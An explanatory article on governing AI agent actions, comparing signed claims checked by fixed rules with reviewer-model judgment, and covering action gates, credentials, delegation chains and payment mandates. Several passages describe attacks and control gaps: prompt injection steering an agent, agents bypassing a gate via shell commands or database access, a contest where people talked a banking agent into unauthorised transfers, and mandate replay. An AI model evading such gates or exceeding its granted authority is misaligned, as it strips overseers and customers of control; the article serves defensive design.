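# Federated claim verification and centralized AI judgment as ways to govern what AI agents do

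## Who decides whether an agent may act

Federated claim verification and centralized AI judgment are two ways to decide whether an AI agent's action may take effect. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks using software tools, often without a person approving each step. Under federated claim verification, separate institutions sign narrow statements such as "the tests passed" or "this licence is valid", and the system that the action would affect checks them against fixed rules. Under centralized AI judgment, a reasoning model assesses the situation and approves or blocks the action.

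Standards bodies are now considering the underlying problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

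### From a tool call to an action gate

An agent that has finished a new feature for an online shop might next try to release it to the live service that customers use. The language model inside the agent cannot do this by itself because it only produces text. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for an authorisation gateway, describes how that text leads to an action. The user sends a message to the agent's runtime, the program that hosts the agent, and the runtime passes the conversation to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular values, such as "deploy version 4.2 to production". The runtime then executes the request on files, command lines or remote services, and nothing outside the conversation changes until it does.

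The action gate is the point, just before execution, at which software allows or blocks a tool call. A common design, described in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), is a hook in the runtime that holds every tool call until a decision comes back. Uchibeke works at APort Technologies, which develops such a gate. The hook is separate from the model's reasoning, so the check still runs even if a prompt injection, meaning text that an attacker plants in a web page or file to steer the model, causes the model to request a deployment. Some gates can also refer an action to a person. The gate in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this for lawful but consequential actions, and it records every decision, including those that stopped an action.

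The gate is still needed alongside other safeguards. Uchibeke points out that training a model to behave well makes harmful acts less likely but does not rule out any particular one. A sandbox, which isolates the effects of what an agent runs, will allow a well-formed request with harmful contents if it falls within the sandbox's limits. And an agent whose job is to release software must be able to reach the live service, so isolation cannot determine whether a particular release should go out.

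The gate descends from an older idea in computer security, the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined US Air Force computers shared by people with different security clearances, where the danger came from a hostile user with a legitimate account. Anderson proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

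The requirement that the mechanism be small enough to check favours rules over models. Anderson found one commercial operating system of the time, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too large to qualify. A policy engine, software that applies written rules to verified claims and always gives the same answer for the same inputs, can plausibly stay small enough. A reviewer model, a language model called separately from the agent's own to decide whether a proposed action may run, cannot, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that no one can check exhaustively. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the point formally, with a theorem that if the gate that allows or denies actions works correctly, contains no language model and sees every action, then nothing the agent's model writes can cause an action that the gate denies.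 The theorem nearly restates its premises, and it leaves open whether the gate denies the right actions.

It is also hard to see every action an agent takes. An agent that can run shell commands might copy its new files straight onto the shop's server and never call the deployment function. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that one agent action can set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services, and that checks inside the runtime may miss some of these routes. One answer is to withhold the deployment credentials from the agent, so that only the gate can allow access to the live service. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) takes this approach in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* for a software release much like the one here.

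### Who is asking, for whom, and whether this may happen now

Deciding whether an agent may act involves three separate questions. Authentication establishes who is making the request, delegation establishes on whose behalf, and authorisation determines whether this action may happen now. A system can get the first two right and still allow an action it shouldn't, such as releasing the wrong software.

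Authentication is the most familiar of these. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave it its usual definition, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Many organisations do not yet do this for agents. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, strings that give anyone who holds them access to a service. Most of the rest let the agent use an employee's credentials. If the shop does that, its logs will attribute the release of version 4.2 to an engineer, and nobody will be able to tell the engineer's actions from the agent's.

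Delegation links the agent to a person or organisation that has authority to give. The head of engineering might let the agent release changes to the shop's product pages, and the agent might let a sub-agent read the code for those pages. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that each step must narrow the set of permitted actions. The agent has no right to alter the payment system, so it cannot give that right to the sub-agent. They find no deployed standard that lets a verifier confirm that every link in a chain of more than one step obeyed the rule.

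Authorisation comes last and determines whether an agent may take a particular action. Uchibeke cites a flaw in a Microsoft server that connects agents to its Azure cloud, which an attacker exploited with a valid credential. The identity check succeeded, but no policy governed what the attacker did next. Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it elsewhere, according to Zhou and Zhang's survey, and an approval can lapse while an action waits in a queue. If the head of engineering approves the release at noon and someone finds a security hole ten minutes later, the gate must take the hole into account.

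Zhou and Zhang also distinguish between informing a decision and authorizing it, which matters for both designs. A code comment that reads "approved for release" may be useful evidence about what happened, but its author may have had no power to approve anything, and an agent reading the comment does not change that.

### What a signature proves

Claim-checking designs rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature, which is sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. Changing a single character of the message breaks the match, and nobody can feasibly make a new matching signature without the private key.

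A valid signature therefore proves that the message came from a holder of that key (its origin) and that nobody has altered it since (its integrity). It does not prove that the message is true. Suppose the shop's testing service signs the claim "version 4.2 passed its tests". The signature is valid even if an engineer has misconfigured the service so that it reports success without running any tests. Someone who steals the service's key can also put valid signatures on false claims. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the whole design depends on two assumptions, the integrity of the signers and the safekeeping of their keys.

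A signature does not show that the signer had the authority to make a claim. The verifier, the party that checks the signature, must decide beforehand whose claims to accept on which subjects, so that a testing service's signature carries no weight on drug licensing, for example. A genuine signature on last week's test results also does not show that this week's release passed. An attestation, a signed claim that someone checked a particular condition, therefore usually covers one action and expires soon.

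Any single signer may be mistaken or dishonest, so these designs use separation of duty, the principle that no one party should be able to complete a sensitive transaction alone. In accounting, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also pay it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar safeguard for computers, a protection mechanism that needs two keys to unlock. In the shop's case, the testing service signs for the tests, the review system for the code review and the scanner for the security scan, while the agent that wrote the code signs for none of them.

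This arrangement stops the agent, or any one signer, from pushing a release through alone, but it does not double-check any single fact. If the tests failed and the testing service signs that they passed, the honest signatures of the reviewer and the scanner will not expose the error.

### Two questions in one comparison

Federated verification and centralized judgment differ in two ways that designers can choose separately. The first is whether the check before an action verifies claims or calls for judgment. A policy engine can confirm that two people reviewed the code. A reviewer model can flag that the agent was asked to correct a spelling mistake but version 4.2 of the software also deletes the customer database, even if nobody thought to write a rule for that mismatch. Saltzer and Schroeder already used the term "prescript" for a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before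 access. The second is whether one body or many run the check, which makes four combinations possible.

| | One body runs the gate | Many bodies run gates |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks claims** | A central authorisation hub | Each affected system verifies for itself |
| **Exercises judgment** | One vendor's model for all customers | Each institution's own reviewer model |

Salfeld-Nebgen's prototype, the Zero-Trust Action Hub, checks claims in one place. The agent collects signed results from the testing, review and scanning services and brings them to the hub. The hub applies a written rule that requires, among other conditions, that at least two reviewers approved and the scanner found no critical flaw. The evidence comes from several parties, but the decision is centralised because whoever runs the hub chooses the rule and which signing keys to accept.

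With many verifiers, each one makes that last choice for itself. The shop's hosting company and the card processor connected to its checkout page could each read the same signed scan result, and the card processor could require a stricter scan. The European Union's digital identity wallet works this way for people. A citizen can present a signed credential to a bank or a university, and each decides what to do with it. As Otsuka and colleagues note, the wallet's rules apply to citizens, not agents, so it is more a model for agent systems than a working example of one.

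Microsoft Defender for AI Agents comes closest to having a single vendor judge agent actions for many customers. Uchibeke describes it as a real-time evaluator that analyses the intent and destination of every agent action. A tool call has no field for intent, so the evaluator has to infer it, and every customer gets these inferences from the same vendor.

Google's Agent Development Kit supports the distributed version. Its hooks let builders install a screening model, such as the small Gemini Flash Lite, and their own policies. A bank and a shop could then give their screening models quite different instructions. But if both use the same underlying model, the two checks share many weaknesses, so counting them as separate overstates their independence.

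Keeping the two choices separate also shows which one an objection applies to. One objection to judgment is that a cleverly worded file might persuade a reviewer model to approve an action, and this applies whether one vendor or fifty institutions run the model. Centralisation is open to the objection that one operator's outage or policy change would affect everyone at once, even if the hub's rules were flawless.

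When a person must approve every action, approval tends to become a formality. Frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading, which NIST's *Back to the Future* calls consent fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful in this way.

Four tests help in choosing among the combinations. The first, wrong approvals, is how often the gate releases software it should have stopped. This has to be weighed against wrong blocks, because a gate that refuses everything never approves wrongly. The second, shared failure, is whether a stolen key or a misled model affects one release or thousands across many companies. The third, later auditing, is whether an outsider can establish, months after a bad release, what information the gate had and why it let the release through. The fourth, room for disagreement, is whether the card processor can refuse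 a release that the hosting company accepts, without either having to persuade the other or a common operator.

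## Signed claims checked by fixed rules

Supporters of federated verification start from how institutions already govern people who can do serious harm. An American doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A separate authority vouches for each, and the doctor does not have to explain the diagnosis to a supervisor first. According to Salfeld-Nebgen, institutions treat judges and financial officers the same way, imposing requirements when they act but not interfering with their deliberation.

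Judges must usually give reasons, which appeal courts read, and hospitals review doctors' decisions when something goes wrong. But most of this scrutiny comes after the act. The licence and the patient record have to be in order before it, which is also when an action gate works.

The argument also applies to AI agents because the facts that make an action right or wrong often lie outside the agent. A request to deploy version 4.2 of the shop's software can name the right tool, with sensible values, and still be a mistake because the tests failed. If the agent wrongly believes they passed, someone who follows every step of its reasoning will see nothing wrong. A gate that requires the testing service's signed result gets the fact from its source. The gate also doesn't depend on how the agent thinks, so the shop can switch models and keep the same gate.

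Supporters also want to avoid relying on any single gatekeeper. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer compare an AI system to a house and argue that a front door that recognises visitors by their own keys is more resilient than one that depends on "a vulnerable central doorman". The shop's separate signers serve the same purpose.

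Much of this thinking came into computer security from business. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had served the military's concern with secrecy at the expense of integrity, which mattered more to companies. A workshop met that October to discuss the paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* sums up their proposal as separation of duties, an audit trail and well-formed transactions. A well-formed transaction lets people change data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent, as when a payment program always debits one account and credits another. Salfeld-Nebgen applies their separation of duties to the gate itself, which evaluates the evidence but produces none of it.

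### The life of a credential

Some facts about an agent, such as which company runs it, stay true for months. These facts usually go in a verifiable credential, a signed claim in a standard format that its holder can present to anyone able to check the issuer's signature. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, explains the roles with a university degree. The university is the issuer, the graduate is the holder, and the verifier is an employer's computer system that checks the degree before a hiring decision.

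*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this arrangement to agents. A controller first creates a pair of keys for the agent and registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party runs. The agent then requests a credential by listing the claims it wants and signing the list with its private key. The issuer checks those claims and, if they hold, signs them with its own key. The shop, for example, could issue a credential that says the agent works for it and handles releases.

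When the agent presents the credential to the hosting company, the company first sends a nonce, a random value it has never used before. The agent signs the credential and the nonce together. An eavesdropper who recorded an earlier presentation cannot reuse it because the nonce has changed, and someone who copied the credential file cannot sign the new nonce without the agent's private key. Finally, the company verifies the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key.

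A credential of this kind describes the agent as it was on the day of issue. Xu and colleagues cite a security analysis of a protocol that agents use to find each other and divide up work. A malicious agent could exaggerate its abilities in its published profile and attract most of the tasks while passing every identity check. They therefore have the verifier also ask the agent for evidence of its current state, such as its workload or the context it is working from. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, their system took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. That is tolerable when two agents first interact but slow for a check before every tool call.

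Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. If a verifier has to ask the issuer whether a credential is still good, the issuer learns where and when the holder uses it. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a W3C standard, gives the example of a driver's licence whose issuer could learn when the holder visits a bar. The standard instead uses one published list for a large batch of credentials, with a single bit for each. A 1 in the credential's position means that the issuer has revoked it. Because the verifier fetches the whole list, the issuer cannot tell which credential is being checked. The smallest permitted list covers 131,072 credentials in 16 kilobytes, and it compresses to a few hundred bytes when only a handful have been revoked. The standard also separates revocation, which is permanent, from suspension, which the issuer can lift.

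Verifiers may keep a copy of the list, and holders may supply a signed copy. Both save time and protect privacy, but a copy can be out of date. If the shop revokes its agent's credential at 12:10, a hosting company that relies on its noon copy will still accept the agent. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the vendor ChainIT, proposes accepting a stored copy for low-risk transactions and requiring a live check for high-risk ones.

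Even when a credential is genuine and unrevoked, the verifier must still decide whether to rely on its claims. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a draft of the standard that W3C adopted in May 2025, has the verifier apply its own business rules to make that decision. This is the federated part of the design, and it is older than AI agents.

### Trusting a key for a purpose

In the mid-1990s a digital certificate typically tied a public key to a person's name. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, pointed out that this did not establish what the key's holder was allowed to do. A bank that received a signed purchase order could learn from the certificate who held the key, but it then had to look up the name in a separate database of permissions to decide whether to trust the key for that purchase. Each application had to build this last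 step for itself, and a mistake there was as dangerous as a forged certificate.

The PolicyMaker system attached permissions directly to keys. A company could state that a particular key may sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns, without referring to the key holders' names or job titles. An application submitted the keys that signed the request, a description of the action, the credentials and its own local policy. PolicyMaker then returned yes, no, or the extra conditions that would make the action acceptable.

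Blaze and colleagues called one of their principles locality of control, meaning that each party decides whose credentials to accept and for what. A customer might accept two certifying authorities for small transactions and insist on a third, more reliable one for large ones. They contrasted this with a plan for a single worldwide tree of authorities, which they thought would force competing companies to trust each other's certifiers, at least indirectly. Locality of control is why the card processor can demand a stricter scan than the hosting company does.

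Trust in PolicyMaker is monotonic, which means that an additional credential can only add to what its holder may do. Revocation needs separate machinery because no credential can withdraw a key's authority to sign. The application has to remove revoked credentials before it queries PolicyMaker, which will accept any that the application misses.

### Passing authority to an agent

A credential describes its holder, whereas delegation gives the holder some of another party's power. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, therefore records delegation in a separate signed object, the delegation grant. It names the giver, the recipient, the permitted actions, any limits, and the key that the recipient must use. Payment systems call their version a mandate. Several grants in a row form a delegation chain,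 and one rule governs every link:

scope(DG<sub>i+1</sub>) ⊆ scope(DG<sub>i</sub>)

DG<sub>i</sub> is a grant, DG<sub>i+1</sub> is the next one down the chain, and ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. This is a formal version of the narrowing rule from Otsuka and colleagues, except that here a recipient may also pass on everything it has. Because the rule holds at each link, everything in the last grant is also in the first, however long the chain. For example, an attacker who takes over the shop's sub-agent can only read the code for the product pages.

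The verifier also checks that each grant has its required fields and a valid signature from the party that issued it. All the grants must be in force at the same time, and a recent enough status list must show that none has been revoked. The agent making the request must prove that it controls the key named in the last grant, so a stolen copy of the chain is useless on its own. The chain must contain no loops and must lead back to someone the verifier trusts. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the request.

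The subset rule compares each grant only with its parent, not with other grants from the same parent. An agent with a $500 budget for cloud computing could therefore give two sub-agents $500 each. Both grants would pass, yet together they allow $1,000 of spending. Blackburn and colleagues deal with a related problem, in which two simultaneous requests each read the same unspent balance. Their protocol sets the amount aside from the shared budget before it authorises a transaction, so that money is no longer available to the second request.

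A flawless chain still does not authorise any particular request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, express this as a failure of implication:

Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Even if user U has delegated power κ to agent A, A's request q may not be authorised. A power covers a class of actions, such as releasing product pages, whereas a request is for one action on one resource, in a particular context and under a particular version of the policy, with its own time and nonce. For example, the head of engineering may have granted the power in March, before a rule forbidding releases during the Christmas rush took effect in December.

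Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that evidence of authorisation must show that the policy is satisfied and be tied to the agent, the request and the context. Without the tie to the agent, a different agent can use the evidence; without the tie to the request, approval to fix a typo could serve for deleting a page; and without the tie to the context, approval for a test server might be accepted on the live one. Their prototype uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it meets a condition without revealing the private facts behind it, but it does not yet implement the tie to context.

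### From a declared intent to a receipt

Salfeld-Nebgen's model, published in June 2026, uses ordinary signatures to tie evidence to a request. The agent delivers the evidence but has no power to carry out the requested action.

1. The agent declares its intent by naming the action it wants, such as deployment to production. The hub, which runs the gate, replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the attestations it requires.
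2. The agent asks each responsible service for an attestation. The service checks its one condition and signs a package that contains its own name, the intent identifier, an expiry time and its findings.
3. The agent hands the attestations to the hub. The hub checks each signature against a public key that it registered in advance, confirms that the identifier matches the declared intent, rejects anything past its expiry, and makes sure that no required attestation is missing.
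4. The hub collects the findings from the attestations that passed and applies a written policy to them. Unless the policy permits the action, the answer is no.
5. If the policy permits it, the hub either carries out the action itself or gives the agent a signed token that is good for that narrow purpose. It records the decision in a log that outsiders can check later and issues a signed receipt once the action is done.

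The hub publishes the requirements for each governed action in machine-readable form, including which services to query, and the agent reads them when it needs them. The shop could therefore add a licence check to its release process without altering the agent. For conditions that depend on a calculation, such as a drug dose, the agent can run approved code and submit a cryptographic proof that the code ran correctly.

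The receipt can serve as evidence for a later action. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent tries to prescribe a drug for a patient who has transferred from another hospital. The policy requires a receipt showing that the release of the patient's records went through the same kind of gate and was completed. Later actions can therefore depend on earlier ones without anyone trusting the agent's account of what it has done.

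### Releasing version 4.2

The example policy for a software release is written in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for access rules. A Cedar rule of this kind specifies an action to permit and the conditions for permitting it. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. Salfeld-Nebgen's rule has six conditions, all of which must hold.

| Fact | Service that signs it | Condition | Value for version 4.2 |
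|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Testing | Yes | Yes |
| Share of code the tests run | Testing | At least 80% | 94.2% |
| Reviewers who approved | Code review | At least 2 | 2 |
| Unresolved review comments | Code review | 0 | 0 |
| Critical vulnerabilities | Security scan | 0 | 0 |
| High-severity vulnerabilities | Security scan | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent declares its intent at noon and the hub replies with the identifier int-7f3a. The three services each sign their findings together with that identifier and an expiry time of 12:05. When the agent returns at 12:02, the signatures match, all three attestations are present and carry int-7f3a, and none has expired. Every condition in the table holds, so the hub releases version 4.2 and issues a receipt. If the scanner had found a single high-severity flaw, the policy would have blocked the release even though the evidence would still have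 been genuine.

The next day the agent wants to release version 4.3, which fails two tests. It still has the testing service's accurate attestation that yesterday's tests passed. The agent declares a new intent, receives a new identifier, collects fresh attestations from the review system and the scanner, and includes the old test result with them. The signature on the old result is valid, but the result carries yesterday's identifier, int-7f3a, which does not match the new one, so the hub rejects the request before applying the policy.

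The agent has few ways around this. If it writes the new identifier into the old attestation, the signature no longer matches. Going back to yesterday's identifier fails because the attestation expired at 12:05, and leaving out the test result fails because the hub requires one.

The sample attestation contains the intent identifier, the result and the coverage, but no version number or fingerprint of the code. The hub can therefore verify that the testing service answered this request, but not that the service tested the same code that is about to go live. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández would close this gap by computing a fingerprint of the full request, including the resource and every value in it, and tying the proof to that fingerprint. In ChainIT's similar protocol for payments, any material change to the payee or amount changes the fingerprint and invalidates the approval.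 A shop could get the same protection by having the testing service sign a fingerprint of the code it tested.

Because of the five-minute window, the hub will also miss a security hole reported at 12:01, after the scanner has signed. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests shorter windows for facts that can change suddenly, or a final check right before the action.

Rules like these are easy to read because the language can express so little. Uchibeke's policies are even more limited, allowing only comparisons of values and checks of membership in lists, with no loops. Evaluation therefore always finishes, in time proportional to the number of rules, which is typically between three and eight. But some reasonable policies do not fit in a single rule, such as Uchibeke's example of allowing a transfer if the caller's manager approved it, the receiving account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below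 the average for the past 30 days. A rival system, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, has a richer language in which rules can refer to one another repeatedly, and by Uchibeke's account it raised models' compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Richer rules catch more but are harder to check for the people who must approve them.

### Passports and constitutions

Two other proposals from 2026 also prefer fixed rules but place the evidence elsewhere. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport puts most of it in a single credential, which lists the agent's permitted actions and their limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks that the passport is active and lists the action, that a set of rules exists for that kind of action, and that someone has verified the agent's owner thoroughly enough. It then tests the call against each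 rule. If the service running these checks is unreachable, the call is refused by default.

The passport suits limits on the action itself. A payment call states the amount that will leave the account, so the engine can compare it directly with the limit. Uchibeke suggests that the same rules could require a minimum test coverage before deployment, but the published procedure compares limits in the passport with values in the tool call, which the agent's model writes. A mistaken or manipulated agent could therefore state a coverage of 95% for untested code. Salfeld-Nebgen's independent attestations are meant to prevent this. *aiAuthZ* adds that the passport identifies the agent but does not authenticate the user behind each message, which matters when several people share one agent.

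Unlike Salfeld-Nebgen, Uchibeke has experimental evidence. In a public contest with a $5,000 prize, participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. The strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have refused honest customers too. The result shows that the policy engine still blocked transfers after participants had persuaded the model, but not how well a policy that permits useful work would separate good transfers from bad ones. A follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), extends the test to 14 models from eight laboratories.

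The first version of the passport has no rules for delegation chains, and it checks each call separately, so an agent could split a forbidden transfer into several small ones. Uchibeke plans to address both gaps in the next version.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes governing a whole task, from planning to settlement, whereas Salfeld-Nebgen governs only single actions and not the steps that lead to them. Ruan objects that the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result, and proposes a separation of powers like that of a constitutional government. One branch sets the rules for a task, another performs it inside protected hardware, and a third verifies the output before anything irreversible happens and sends disputes to a collectively run tribunal. Programs on a blockchain enforce the boundaries between the branches.

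That ambition makes the proposal hard to assess. Ruan illustrates it with a cross-border financial settlement that exists only as a design, and the plan calls for more than sixty specialised institutions, most of which would have to be built before anyone could test the whole system. *AgentCity* (2026) implements the separation of powers in a smaller working system on a blockchain and includes an experiment on simulated economies of 50 to 1,000 agents. A shop deciding about version 4.2 can adopt signed test results without first knowing whether those agents divide up work and write sensible rules for themselves.

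### Delay, engineering and the list of governed actions

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting attestations from several outside services takes time and engineering work, which may be excessive for routine actions, but gives no timings. Uchibeke's engine takes a median of 53 milliseconds on its server, excluding the network trip from the customer, but it only has to look up a passport, apply a few rules and sign the decision. A hub that needs fresh answers from three services will usually be slower. The model can be extended with new kinds of action and new signers, but it is a poor fit for an agent that performs thousands of small actions an hour.

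Each service that signs also needs a key, a way to keep it safe, and a connection that agents can use. The hub's operator has to register those keys and replace them when they change. Outages also become more disruptive. Saavedra Martinez notes that a verifier that rejects anything it cannot confirm will reject legitimate requests when a status service is down. The shop might be unable to release an urgent security fix because the scanner is offline. Saavedra Martinez allows a short grace period for details that the policy marks as non-critical, so someone has to decide in advance which details those are.

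The hub enforces whatever policy it has, so it will consistently apply a coverage threshold of 80% even if that is the wrong threshold. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and is weak evidence that they test the right things. The hub also checks only the action that the agent declares, which may not be what its user intended.

An organisation first has to choose which actions to govern. Salfeld-Nebgen's model includes no method for choosing and leaves the decision to each organisation's judgment. The hub has no control over actions left off the list. If the shop governs deployments but overlooks direct changes to the database, an agent with database access can delete every customer record without collecting any signatures.

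## Signed mandates in payments

Payments are the first commercial test of the federated design. A card purchase already passes through the shop, its payment processor, the card network and the bank that issued the card. These companies have different interests, and any of them can refuse a purchase or lose money on a bad one. But their systems were designed for purchases where a person presses "buy". When an agent does the buying, the card details alone do not show whether the customer wanted the purchase.

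Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that these companies could check mandates signed on the user's behalf. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol, that the first version dealt mainly with purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that this version lets an agent complete a purchase alone, for example by buying scarce tickets the moment they go on sale.

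### Two mandates in two stages

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the user's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. It goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. This means a purchase doesn't require the merchant to learn the customer's budget or the card network to see what the customer is buying.

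Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before anyone has chosen an item, while a closed one authorises a single finalised purchase. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates themselves. If they will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

The user consents on a "trusted surface", a screen that displays the mandate and must not rely on a language model. The specification treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it also requires each company to verify mandates with deterministic code, even if the company uses a language model elsewhere.

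### A pair of shoes bought overnight

Suppose a customer wants a running shoe that has sold out in size 42. On Monday evening the customer asks a shopping agent to buy one pair as soon as it is back in stock, for at most $120 including delivery, from either of two shops, before the end of the month. The purchase would follow the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoe, the size and the two shops, and the payment mandate gives the card, the $120 limit and the end date. The customer reads both on the trusted surface and confirms with a face scan, and the surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no one else can use them. The payment mandate also contains a fingerprint of the checkout mandate, which keeps the pair together.
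2. At 3 a.m. on Thursday one of the shops has the shoe again at $112. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the item and the price.
3. The agent writes two closed mandates and signs them. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's checkout and a fingerprint of the open mandate it came from.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them, sometimes together with the card network, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
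5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks the mandates and asks its payment processor to take the money. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

| Party | What it checks before the money moves |
|---|---|
| Shop | The shoe, size and shop fit the customer's limits, and the closed mandate refers to the checkout the shop signed |
| Credential provider | The amount, card and date fit the customer's limits |
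| Card network, if it takes part | The same payment limits |
| Payment processor | The token belongs to this checkout |
| Card issuer | The usual things, such as whether the card is active and the money is available |

The credential provider would refuse to issue a token at $125, and the shop would have to reject a basket containing a size 43. Attaching the payment mandate to a different basket fails because the fingerprints no longer match. A shop or credential provider that cannot tell whether a limit holds can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the purchase in person. The agent also cannot leave the mandate out, because the rules of UCP, a companion protocol for online shopping, prohibit a merchant that has agreed to use AP2 from completing a checkout without one.

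The issuer's row is short because, as Aviv and colleagues point out, AP2 does not change what the issuer does. The shop's row matters more because only the shop compares the goods with the customer's instructions before the sale, and it profits from the sale. A dishonest shop could approve an item in the wrong size, and the credential provider would see only a payment within the limit. The mandates and receipts would then serve as evidence in a dispute, though AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others.

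The checks may also be less separate than they appear in the table. AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles, and lets a merchant hand its checks to its payment processor.

### Using a mandate more than once

If the shop's receipt gets lost, the agent may try again. A second pair at $112 fits the same limits, so the customer could end up with two pairs. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, but this rule works only if the agent obeys it.

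Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, instead make the verifier responsible for preventing misuse of mandates. Their proposal, which came from eBay, ties each mandate to a particular task, agent, merchant and type of action. The verifier also keeps a short-term record of accepted mandates so that it can refuse a second use. In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the misused mandates, while theirs stopped all of them and took about 4 milliseconds per check. This result is unsurprising, since the simulated attacks were the kinds of misuse that the two checks target. The more useful finding is that a verifier needs both checks, because a mandate's first use could be at the wrong shop and the right shop could charge twice. Version 0.2, which came after the proposal, added some defences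 against replay.

Recurring purchases are harder because some repetition is legitimate. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders cost $70, $90 and $90, a fourth for $80 takes the total over the limit. The customer's signature is still valid, and a grocer who has not seen the other orders cannot tell that the limit has been exceeded.

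Someone therefore has to keep the running total. In September 2026, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, proposed a shared service for this, where the companies involved in a payment could look up what the customer has authorised. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the draft as a basis for discussion, with comments due by the end of that month. With such a service, the separate verifiers would again depend on a common record, at least for budgets.

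### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

A verifier also needs to know whose signature is on an open mandate. AP2 lets customers sign with their own keys, but it also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after the customer approves. In the second case, the merchant's only evidence that the customer agreed is the provider's claim.

In Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, customers authorize an agent with their own key. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs a credential that links the customer to a card and lasts about a year. The customer then signs a statement of what the agent may do, including spending limits. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard's own account, adds that the record covers the agent's dealings with the merchant.

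The record uses selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal only the signed details that a verifier needs. The signature covers a fingerprint of each detail, computed with added random data so that nobody can guess the detail from the fingerprint. The verifier recomputes the fingerprints of the revealed details to confirm that they belong to the signed record. For example, a bank could check the $120 limit without learning the customer's shoe size.

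Much of Verifiable Intent overlaps with AP2, whose mandates also state limits and use the same format. Nishant Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says that AP2 coordinates the parties to a purchase, while Verifiable Intent supplies evidence that any of them can check, including under other payment protocols. The practical benefit is to the issuer. In the shoe example, the bank could confirm that its customer had set a $120 limit, whereas today it would see only a $112 charge.

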